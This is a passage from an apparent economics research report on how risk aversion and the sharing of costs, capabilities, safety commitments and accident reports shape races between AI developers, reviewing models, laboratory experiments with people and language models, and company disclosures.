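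Caution also discourages sharing in other research on private costs. *Note on Risk Aversion and Sharing of Firm-Specific Information in Duopolies* (Kao and Hughes, 1993) finds that firms competing on quantity prefer secrecy in more cases as they become more risk-averse. *Cost information sharing with uncertainty averse firms* (Tapking, 2004) finds that firms share their costs if they mildly dislike not knowing the odds, but not if they strongly dislike it.

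Hviid found that risk aversion can also give firms a reason to share information where earlier research had found none. His result doesn't contradict the others, because his firms have private information about demand, which affects both of them. Developers who refuse to share their costs might therefore still share forecasts of demand.

### What customers gain

Earlier research found that customers always lose when firms competing on quantity disclose their costs to each other, and the first column of the table shows the same result. When developers know each other's costs, one cuts back as the other expands, so total output and the price vary less. This hurts customers because they buy more when the price is low, and so gain more from a low price than they lose from an equally unusual high one.

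*Sharing of Cost Related Information Can Increase Consumer Welfare Under Risk-aversion* (Mungan, 2019) shows that risk aversion can reverse this result when a risk-averse firm competes with a risk-neutral rival whose cost is uncertain. Customers gain on average from sharing if the risk-averse firm is risk-averse enough or the market is large enough, because removing the uncertainty leads that firm to produce more. But the risk-averse firm agrees to share only if its risk aversion is below a limit and the market is small enough. Its rival is willing to share in a wider range of cases, so whether they share depends on the risk-averse firm's consent.

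The same conflict appears when both developers are risk-averse. In the example above, customers gain from sharing if *R* is above about 0.0010, and developers gain if it is below about 0.0015. A voluntary exchange benefits both customers and developers only between those values. Above about 0.0015, customers would gain but developers would refuse to share unless a rule required it. These calculations leave out collusion, which sharing cost information might make easier.

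### Who would reveal its costs

When developers share their costs, each gains more from revealing its own cost than from learning its rival's. *Risk and Revelation* (Creane, 1995) makes this point about firms that maximise expected profit. In the example, a developer's average profit is 425 when both costs are secret. It rises by 19 if only that developer commits to reveal its cost, and by 11 if only its rival does.

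The developer has to commit before it knows its cost. Suppose instead that it could first learn whether its cost is 30 or 50, then choose whether to prove it. Proving a cost of 30 raises its average profit from 625 to 711, because the rival cuts back, while proving a cost of 50 lowers its average profit from 225 to 178. Only low-cost developers would volunteer the information, but rivals would then take silence as a sign of high costs. If proof is easy, voluntary disclosure can therefore reveal everyone's costs, including those of developers that would rather hide them.

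The incentive reverses under price competition, where Creane finds that committing to reveal one's cost lowers expected profit. Suppose a developer sells 100 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ units at its own price *p*₁ and its rival's price *p*₂, and each cost is 30 or 50. Its average profit is 850 if it keeps its cost secret and 844 if it commits to reveal it. If it reveals a low cost, its rival charges less, which hurts the developer when it has the most to sell.

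Disclosure can raise prices when risk-averse developers bid for a single contract, because they no longer bid low out of caution, as they did under secrecy in the earlier example.

Ordinary financial disclosure doesn't reveal to rivals what a unit of research costs a developer. Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, for example, gives its losses and compute commitments only as totals.

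### Sharing costs in a research contest

Publishing developers' costs slows research a little if the developers are risk-averse. The table gives new calculations for the earlier contest, in which the prize is 100 and each developer's cost per unit of research is equally likely to be 1 or 2. It shows how much research each developer buys when *R* is 0.02.

| Actual costs | Research with private costs | Research with public costs |
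|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 20.6 each | 19.0 each |
| 1 and 2 | 20.6 and 7.1 | 18.8 and 2.5 |
| Both 2 | 7.1 each | 9.5 each |

Disclosure reduces average research per developer by 10%, from 13.8 to 12.5 units. Most of the fall comes from pairs with unequal costs. A high-cost developer that knows it faces a low-cost rival almost gives up, and its chance of winning drops from 26% to 12%. But two high-cost developers race harder, because each learns that it has a real chance of winning.

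With *R* = 0.005, disclosure lowers average research by only 2%, and with *R* = 0 it has no effect on the average. A regulator would therefore do little to slow research by publishing costs unless developers are very risk-averse. Disclosure would also widen the lead of whichever developer has cheap compute.

### Revealing capabilities

In AI race models, disclosure usually concerns capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which no team knows any capability, even its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows them all. Capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and luck plays no part. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, the winner's safety level is

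- *μ*/(*en*) if no team knows any capability
- *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) if each team knows only its own capability, where *x* is the winner's
- Δ/*e* if all capabilities are public, where Δ is the winner's lead over the second team

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The public formula follows from the second team's choice of whether to overtake the leader. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, and its average payoff would then also be *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose before the second team gains by overtaking.

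The next table applies their formulas for the chance of disaster to two teams.

| *e* | *μ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A regulator can't make developers forget what they have learned about their own systems, so the useful comparison today is between the last two columns.

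Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as an *information hazard*, a case in which spreading true information causes harm. They say that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but acknowledge later in the paper that their formulas do not always support this. When *e* is 0.5, public capabilities are safer than private ones until *μ* reaches about 1.67.

Disclosure can raise or lower the leader's safety level. Take a leader with a capability of 1.2 in a race with an *e* of 0.9. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.63 whatever its rival's capability is. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, it can choose complete safety, because the rival can't catch up. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.11.

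Which effect is larger depends partly on *μ*. Private races are dangerous when both teams are weak, since only weak teams take large risks, while public races are dangerous when the two are close. As *μ* rises, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/*μ*², but the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/*μ*. Secrecy therefore becomes the safer condition once capability matters enough. For two teams and a *μ* of at least 1 + *e*, this happens when

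*μ* > [(1 + *e*)² + *e*²]/(3*e*).

The condition printed by Emery-Xu and colleagues has a cube where the first square should be, which is apparently a misprint. The limits it gives are therefore too high.

### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race and conclude that public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when the race is highly decisive. An earlier version of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a limit on the finding by Armstrong and colleagues. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public capabilities become more dangerous when decisiveness *m* exceeds 6.

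Luck makes a close race less dangerous because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win. In the earlier formula for two equally capable developers, with an *e* of 0.9, the safety level rises from 0.22 to 0.44 as *m* falls from 10 to 5. Developers that don't know how close they are respond less to luck, because on average they expect a wider gap, and a small change in luck has little effect on who wins when the gap is wide.

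The figure of 6 is only a rough guide. The formula for private capabilities is exact only without luck, as the section on safety showed. The example also happens to be one where the two conditions are almost equally dangerous without luck, since the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 49.5% chance of disaster for both. Secrecy isn't always safer in a decisive race. The table above assumes no luck, yet public capabilities are safer in two of its five rows.

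Risk aversion strengthens the case for disclosing capabilities because it works like lower enmity. In a race without luck, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, disclosure cuts the chance of disaster from 48% to 26% if developers have square-root utility, and from 56% to 42% if they maximise their average payoff. Risk aversion also raises the value of *μ* at which secrecy becomes safer, from 1.67 to 2.

### Evidence from earlier technology races

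Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Accurate disclosure might have prevented much of that build-up.

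The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It revealed a close race, and the United States responded by giving its delayed satellite programme new priority, launching a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and avoided setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but not which one is more common, because the paper gives only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, and the cases differ in many other ways. Khrushchev's boast was also a false claim that nobody could check, which is a different problem from withholding information. An AI developer that exaggerates its progress to attract investors could provoke its rivals in the same way.

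### Disclosure and agreements

Disclosure could undermine an agreement if a developer that discovers it is ahead no longer wants to take part. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test this for a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The pledge makes winning less valuable compared with losing. If developers pledge a share *τ* and regard the donations as a fraction *d* as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from *e* to

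*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

With *e* = 0.9, *τ* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.5. A leader that is 0.25 ahead in a public race then raises its safety from 0.28 to 0.5.

Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, and that this knowledge often makes them more willing to join. The pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, so a firm can't withdraw and still benefit from its rivals' restraint. They also assume that the winner pays what it pledged, although winning might make it powerful enough to refuse.

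Disclosure also lets developers respond to each other over time, which is why shorter delays made pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Models in which everyone chooses once leave out this benefit, so they probably understate the value of disclosing capabilities when developers can slow down in response.

### Revealing safety effort

In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu and their colleagues, developers choose their safety levels at the same time, so neither can influence the other by announcing a level first. In a new calculation, one of two equally capable developers can announce first. They again compete with *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, which led to a 60% chance of disaster when they chose at the same time.

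Now suppose developer 1 publicly commits to a safety level before developer 2 chooses its own. Developer 1's best choice is complete safety, and developer 2 responds with a safety level of 0.89. The chance of disaster falls to 8%. Developer 1 now wins only a quarter of the time, but its average payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.59, because losing to a careful rival is much better than a disaster. With an *e* of 0.9, the chance of disaster falls from 78% to 16%.

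Developer 2's average payoff is even higher, at 0.79, so each developer would rather the other committed first. The commitment also has to be binding. If developer 1 could secretly lower its safety after developer 2 had chosen, it would, and developer 2 would expect this and ignore the announcement.

Audits under the White House Accord of September 2026 could let rivals check a company's safety claims, but the accord has no penalties to stop a company from abandoning its controls when a rival gets close. Publishing a safety budget would be even less effective, because a smaller budget can accompany a safer system, as in the earlier calculations.

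### Revealing accidents

Developers can learn about the safety of their own systems from a report of an accident at a rival. In the release game by Choi and colleagues, each of the two developers' systems had a 55% chance of being unsafe, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. A developer that learns its rival's system is unsafe should raise its estimate of the chance that its own is unsafe from 55% to 78%. If it learns that its rival's is safe, it should lower the estimate to 28%. With the profits and losses in that example, it would hold back if its rival's system was unsafe and release if it was safe.

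Reports like these could also encourage each developer to wait for the other to take the risk. Sharing faults found in internal tests would reduce this problem, since everyone could learn from them before anyone released a system.

A developer may prefer to hide an accident, but risk aversion lowers the fine needed to make it report. Suppose an accident costs the developer 10 if hidden and 30 if reported, because customers leave. An inspector has a 20% chance of finding a hidden accident and imposing a fine. A developer that cares only about average profit reports the accident if the fine is at least 100. With exponential utility and *R* = 0.01, a fine of about 75 is enough, because the developer accepts a higher average cost to avoid the risk of being fined.

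## Testing the predictions against experiments and company records

Experiments give the models mixed support. In laboratory contests, people who dislike risk tend to spend a little less, as the models predict, but most people spend far more than the models predict for any attitude to risk. In an experiment designed as an AI race, measured risk aversion made no detectable difference. Company records can't show whether risk aversion explains a developer's precautions, because several other motives would lead to the same ones.

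### Predictions that could fail

The models predict that spending on research falls as risk aversion rises. In the earlier contest with equal, known costs, spending fell by 24% at *R* = 0.02. The prediction would be wrong if more risk-averse players spent as much as less risk-averse ones.

When costs are private, high-cost developers should cut research the most, by about three times as much as low-cost developers at the same *R*. Equal cuts would count against the model, even if average spending fell as predicted.

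The AI race models also predict that a developer will take less care when it thinks a rival is close, as the leader did in the race without luck. If leaders took the same care no matter how far ahead they were, the models would be wrong about what drives unsafe development.

### An AI race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each participant ran a company that raced against one other participant's. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

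| Own choice | Payoff if rival chooses Safe | Payoff if rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race had at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had moved further won 100, and companies that tied got 50 each. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A payoff of 100 was worth £2.

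After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had registered a prediction that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

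That difference may partly reflect who took part. The researchers ran the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

### Why risk preference may not have shown up

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest paid 28 either way and the riskiest paid 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often participants chose Unsafe. A rough calculation from the published estimates gives a 95% range in which the boldest participants chose Unsafe anywhere from 9 percentage points less often to 6 points more often than the most cautious.

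The gambles also measured how risk-averse the participants were. The average choice was close to the gamble between 20 and 44. Under exponential utility, someone who chose that gamble has an *R* between 0.023 and 0.039. The prize of 100 is two to four times that person's risk tolerance, so risk aversion should have noticeably affected the participants' behavior.

Risk aversion need not have had much effect on how often participants chose Unsafe, though. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A participant who also always chooses Unsafe ties and has a 40% chance of keeping 68. With *R* = 0.03, that gamble is worth 14.3. A participant who chooses Safe once loses the race by half a step but keeps 16.6 for certain, because losers never suffer setbacks. The risk-averse participant would therefore choose Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds,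 while one who cared only about the average payoff would choose it in all nine, because the gamble is worth 27.2 on average.

The share of Unsafe choices is therefore a poor measure of how much risk a participant accepted. A later analysis of the same data, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, fits this explanation. It found almost no correlation (−0.015) between the gamble a participant chose and how often they chose Unsafe. But gamble choices did differ between groups of participants sorted by the pattern of their first five rounds (*p* = 0.001). This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

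### What did predict unsafe choices

Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.9 for a participant who had just chosen Safe. The regression the researchers had planned in advance accounts for differences between pairs in their general tendency to choose Unsafe. It gives a factor of only 1.3, which is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

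The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When a participant and their rival had both just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead lowered the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% (*p* = 0.048). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same estimates imply that each additional step ahead raised those odds by 19%. In a simpler regression that ignores these combinations of previous choices, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

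The rules also mean that even an extremely cautious participant should choose Unsafe once their company is too far behind to win, because the company can no longer suffer a setback and Unsafe earns 1.4 more in every round whatever the rival does. A real developer that is losing a race doesn't have this protection, since its system could still cause an accident.

These regressions also do not test whether people take less care when a rival is close. They use a scale that runs from far behind to far ahead, whereas the models predict the most danger when the companies are nearly level. Testing this prediction would require measuring the size of the gap, regardless of which company is ahead.

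The experiment also had no private costs, because every participant faced the same payoffs and knew it. Participants could see their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The results therefore can't show whether high-cost developers retreat, or how people behave when they have to guess how close a rival is.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models also varied much less than people. Of the eleven patterns of play the researchers identified across all the races, people showed every one, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

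Some AI models reacted to risk far more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. An evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts a similar switch. At its main settings, it predicts that 99% of play is Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People chose Unsafe more than half the time even at 90%, and the evolutionary model comes close to their behaviour only when a lot of randomness is added.

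The researchers also told some models how willing to take risks they should be. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. This shows that the models follow instructions about risk, not that their own risk preferences affect their choices, so it can't make up for the lack of an effect in people.

Some of the models may also have misunderstood the game. The researchers tested understanding in detail in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Its choices could also depend on which letter stood for Safe, although the letters did not affect the game.

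Language models could help test the theory of private costs, since researchers can run thousands of races cheaply and give each player a secret cost. In these races, though, players had no secret costs. As in the human experiment, they all had the same payoffs and could see each other's progress.

### Contests with private costs

*An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information* (Brookins and Ryvkin, 2013) examines a situation closer to the problem of private costs. People competed in groups of two or four, and the experiment varied whether they knew each other's costs. Theory predicts that the effect of knowing these costs depends on group size.

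A new calculation assumes that players care only about their average payoff, the prize is 100, and each player's cost per unit is equally likely to be 1 or 2. With two players, each buys 17.7 units on average whether or not costs are public. With four, each buys 14.0 if costs are private and 13.3 if they are public, because high-cost players often drop out when they see that their rivals have low costs. Brookins and Ryvkin found that people's behaviour in their own contests only partly matched the theory.

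People also depart from the theory when the private information is about the value of the prize. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista studied two-player contests in which one player moves first. Participants behaved more as if they were following a simple rule of thumb than working out the equilibrium.

### People spend too much

*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) measured risk aversion directly, in contests between three players whose costs were not private. When all three chose at once, they invested about 50% more than the equilibrium amount for players who care only about their average payoff. More risk-averse people invested less, as the models predict, but the association was statistically significant only when all three players chose at once and, when they chose one after another, for the first and third players. The researchers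 did not find that risk aversion mattered most for players who moved first, although they had thought it might because those players know least about what the others will do.

Attitudes to risk alone can hardly explain overspending of 50%. By a new calculation, three risk-averse players with *R* = 0.03 who compete for a prize of 100 should each spend 54% less than risk-neutral players, who care only about their average payoff. Even players who enjoy risk, with a negative *R*, would spend at most about 9% more than risk-neutral players under exponential utility. Something else must raise spending, such as the enjoyment of winning. If risk-neutral players valued winning itself at half the prize, they would spend exactly 50% more.

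In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players bid in two stages, and about 10% of them bid more in total than the prize was worth, so they were sure to lose money even if they won. Players also gave up more often than predicted. Total bids of zero were much more common than total bids at a certain cutoff, although the two should have been equally common. This supports the idea that players who expect to lose retreat, but they may have been discouraged by their position without being especially averse to risk.

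Overspending also appears when the highest spender always wins. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* tested such contests, including one in which each player privately knew the value of the prize. Average spending was above the equilibrium, and players often spent either very little or a great deal. Risk aversion predicts a similar split, because it makes weak players spend less and strong ones spend more. But the same split would appear if some players gave up while others enjoyed winning.

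First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, are the closest laboratory match to bidding for a single customer. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), two people bid for an item with a private value to each. In the first-price format, 86% of bids were higher than a bidder who cared only about the average payoff would have made. Risk aversion predicts these higher bids, and for an AI developer the equivalent would be a lower price.

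The same experiment gives two reasons for doubt. First, people also bid too high in 39% of cases in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other person's bid and bidding one's true value is always best, however much one dislikes risk. Second, measured risk aversion made little difference. A bidder with square-root utility should raise its bid by 67 cents for each extra dollar of value, compared with 50 cents for one who cares only about the average payoff. The estimated gap between risk-averse people and others was at most 4.5 cents in any auction format.

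Laboratory estimates of *R* can't be applied to companies. In the AI race experiment, an *R* of 0.03 per experimental unit equals 1.5 per pound. At higher stakes, that value would lead to the same absurd choices as in Hansson's example. Experiments can show whether people respond to risk in the predicted direction, but they provide little evidence of how strongly a developer would respond when billions are at stake.

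### Recovering hidden costs from what firms sell

Economists can also test models with market data. They usually can't see firms' private costs, but they can infer those costs from what firms sell if they assume that firms follow an equilibrium rule. In the earlier quantity example, a developer's cost is 100, minus its rival's average output of 20, minus twice its own output. A developer that sells 25 units must have a cost of 30, and one that sells 15 a cost of 50.

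Aryal and Zincenko had to do more than this for crude oil, because they did not know the demand curve either. Their method has four steps:

1. They find the slope of demand from periods when one country's output is at its lowest. In their model, this happens only when demand is weakest and the costs that all countries share are highest. Any remaining changes in price must come from changes in the other countries' output.
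2. They add the slope times total output to the price, which gives the strength of demand in each month.
3. They measure how much each country's output rises when demand is stronger. A weak response means a high *λ*, the rate at which unit costs rise with output.
4. They hold the shared conditions fixed and look at how much a country's output still varies. Since a country sells less when its private cost is higher, this variation reveals the distribution of its private costs.

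They had only 336 months of data, so they did not apply these steps directly. They put the 20 countries into six groups, assumed a flexible family of shapes for the cost distributions, and chose the parameter values that best fitted the recorded prices and quantities.

They then calculated that if every country knew the others' costs, average output would be 7% higher and the price 18% lower. In the two-developer example, making costs public did not change average output when the developers cared only about average profit. The oil result probably differs because some countries would stop producing once they knew how cheaply others could produce, a possibility the straight-line rule does not allow for.

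These estimates depend on a simplified model of the oil market, which Aryal and Zincenko acknowledge leaves out cartel agreements and the choice between selling oil now and saving it for later. They also write that output varies three times as much when costs are private as when they are public. They probably reversed the comparison, since disclosure made output more variable in the two-developer example.

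### Mistaking caution for high costs

Aryal and Zincenko assume that every country maximises expected profit. If firms are risk-averse, the method can give the wrong costs. Suppose the two developers in the quantity game have *R* = 0.03125. A developer with a cost of 30 sells 21.1 units and one with a cost of 50 sells 13.1. An economist who assumed that they maximised expected profit, and that unit costs did not rise with output, would estimate their costs at 40.6 and 56.6, overestimating both and underestimating the difference between them.

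Estimating *λ* would give the economist in this example a value of 0.5 and the correct private costs of 30 and 50, but the economist would still mistake the developers' caution for rising unit costs.

An estimate of *λ* can therefore serve as an upper limit on risk aversion about rivals' costs, since some or all of *λ* may come from costs that actually rise. The limit for oil is unclear. The text of Aryal and Zincenko gives a *λ* of 0.016 and a demand slope of 0.025, while their table of results gives 0.0007 and 0.033. *λ* is 64% of the slope using the figures in the text, more than in the example with very cautious developers. The figures in the table put it at 2%, which leaves almost no room for risk aversion. The 95% confidence interval for *λ* runs from almost zero to 0.022, so the data are consistent with either conclusion.

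### What developers publish about safety

Company accounts contain little evidence for testing the safety predictions. Accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research, but not how much of it goes to safety. That share would be hard to measure anyway, since the same training can make a model both safer and more useful.

Promises to devote a share of resources to safety are also hard to interpret. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If a company's computing power grows tenfold after such a promise, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total. Staff numbers have a similar weakness, because a company can double its safety team while tripling the number of people who build new systems.

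To test the models, researchers would need to know how much each developer spends on safety and on performance, and how often each developer's systems fail the same tests. Even perfect figures for safety spending would not be enough on their own, because a developer that spends less on safety can still be safer if it also spends less on performance.

### Why a pause does not reveal risk aversion

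Pauses and delays are more visible than budgets, but they have too many possible causes. Suppose a developer can pause training for a month at a cost of 5. Doing so would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, and an accident would cost the developer 50. If it cares only about average profit, the pause is worth 4 to it, so it carries on. Changing any one of these assumptions can make it pause:

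| Change | Most the developer would pay for the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| It is risk-averse, with *R* = 0.02 | 6.2 |
| It would also owe 20 in damages after an accident | 5.6 |
| It would also lose 20 from customers who left | 5.6 |
| A regulator would fine it 2 for carrying on | 6.0 |
| It gives a 2% weight to a public loss of 1,000 | 5.6 |
| It thinks the initial chance of an accident is 13% | 5.5 |

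An outsider would see the same pause in every row after the first. The developer's explanation may not help much to tell those rows apart, because the developer could truthfully say in all of them that it had paused for safety.

A developer may also delay a release because it can't reverse the release afterward. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download and run. He wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out. Being unable to reverse a release is a good reason to wait even for a company that is not risk-averse.

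Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and releasing it would earn 10 if it is safe and lose 30 if it is unsafe. Releasing it now is worth 2 on average. If tests would cost 1 and reveal for certain whether the model is safe, waiting for the results is worth 7. But if the company could withdraw an unsafe model after losing only 3, releasing it at once would be worth 7.4. A company that maximizes expected profit would therefore delay a downloadable model to test it, but immediately release the same model through its own website, where the company can switch the model off.

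Precautions against an unproven danger are just as hard to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. A company might do this because it dislikes unknown odds, because it has publicly promised such safeguards for dangerous models and wants to protect its reputation, or because it cares about the people an attack might harm.

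These explanations have different implications for policy. If a developer pauses because it might have to pay damages, a cap on liability would make it less careful. A cap would have much less effect on a developer that pauses out of concern for other people. A developer that pauses to protect its reputation may take less care over systems that it uses only internally.

### Data that would separate the explanations

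Insurance is one of the better tests of risk aversion. In the example, an accident costs the developer 5 on average if it does not pause. A developer that cares only about average profit would pay at most 5 for full insurance, while one with *R* = 0.02 would pay up to 7.9. Concern for the public would not make a developer pay more than 5, because insurance only moves the cost of an accident to someone else. However, a company that would face heavy extra costs in a bankruptcy would also pay more than 5, and the test works only for accidents that insurers are willing to cover.

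Researchers could also compare how often a developer pauses before and after it buys insurance. Full cover would remove the developer's own financial reasons for pausing, unless the insurer required precautions. If it kept pausing as often, it would probably be acting out of concern for others, to protect its reputation, or because of regulation.

Internal forecasts would show whether a developer paused because it expected more accidents than its rivals did. Developers would have to record these forecasts before deciding, since afterwards they might adjust them to justify the decision. Auditors could keep the forecasts confidential for a few years. Auditors could also record precautions that a developer never announced, since it is less likely to have taken those for the sake of its reputation.

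If a new rule raises fines in one place and a developer becomes more careful only there, regulation is the likely cause. If a developer takes more care than any rule requires to prevent harms it could not be sued for, concern for others becomes a more plausible motive.

Researchers could use a disclosure rule to tell risk aversion apart from rising unit costs. In the quantity game, disclosure raised the average output of developers with *R* = 0.03125 from 17.1 units to 20. Developers that maximize expected profit and whose unit costs rise with a *λ* of 0.5 would also sell 17.1 units before the rule, but they would still sell 17.1 after it. Researchers would need monthly figures for each developer's prices and sales of AI use from before and after the rule.

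A better laboratory race would give each player a secret cost and hide the rival's progress. Researchers would ask players how close they thought their rival was, and measure risk aversion using gambles with stakes as large as the prize. In some races, accidents could also reduce a donation to charity, to test how much players care about harm to others. Pieroth and colleagues have computed approximate equilibria for contests with several rounds, risk-averse players and correlated private information, so their method could produce predictions for such an experiment.

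The experiment would have to be large. In the contest with private costs, a high-cost player with *R* = 0.02 buys 7.1 units of research and one who ignores risk buys 11.8. If individual spending has a standard deviation of 20, researchers would need about 280 high-cost players of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *R* = 0.005, the difference shrinks to 0.9 units, and researchers would need about 7,700 of each type.
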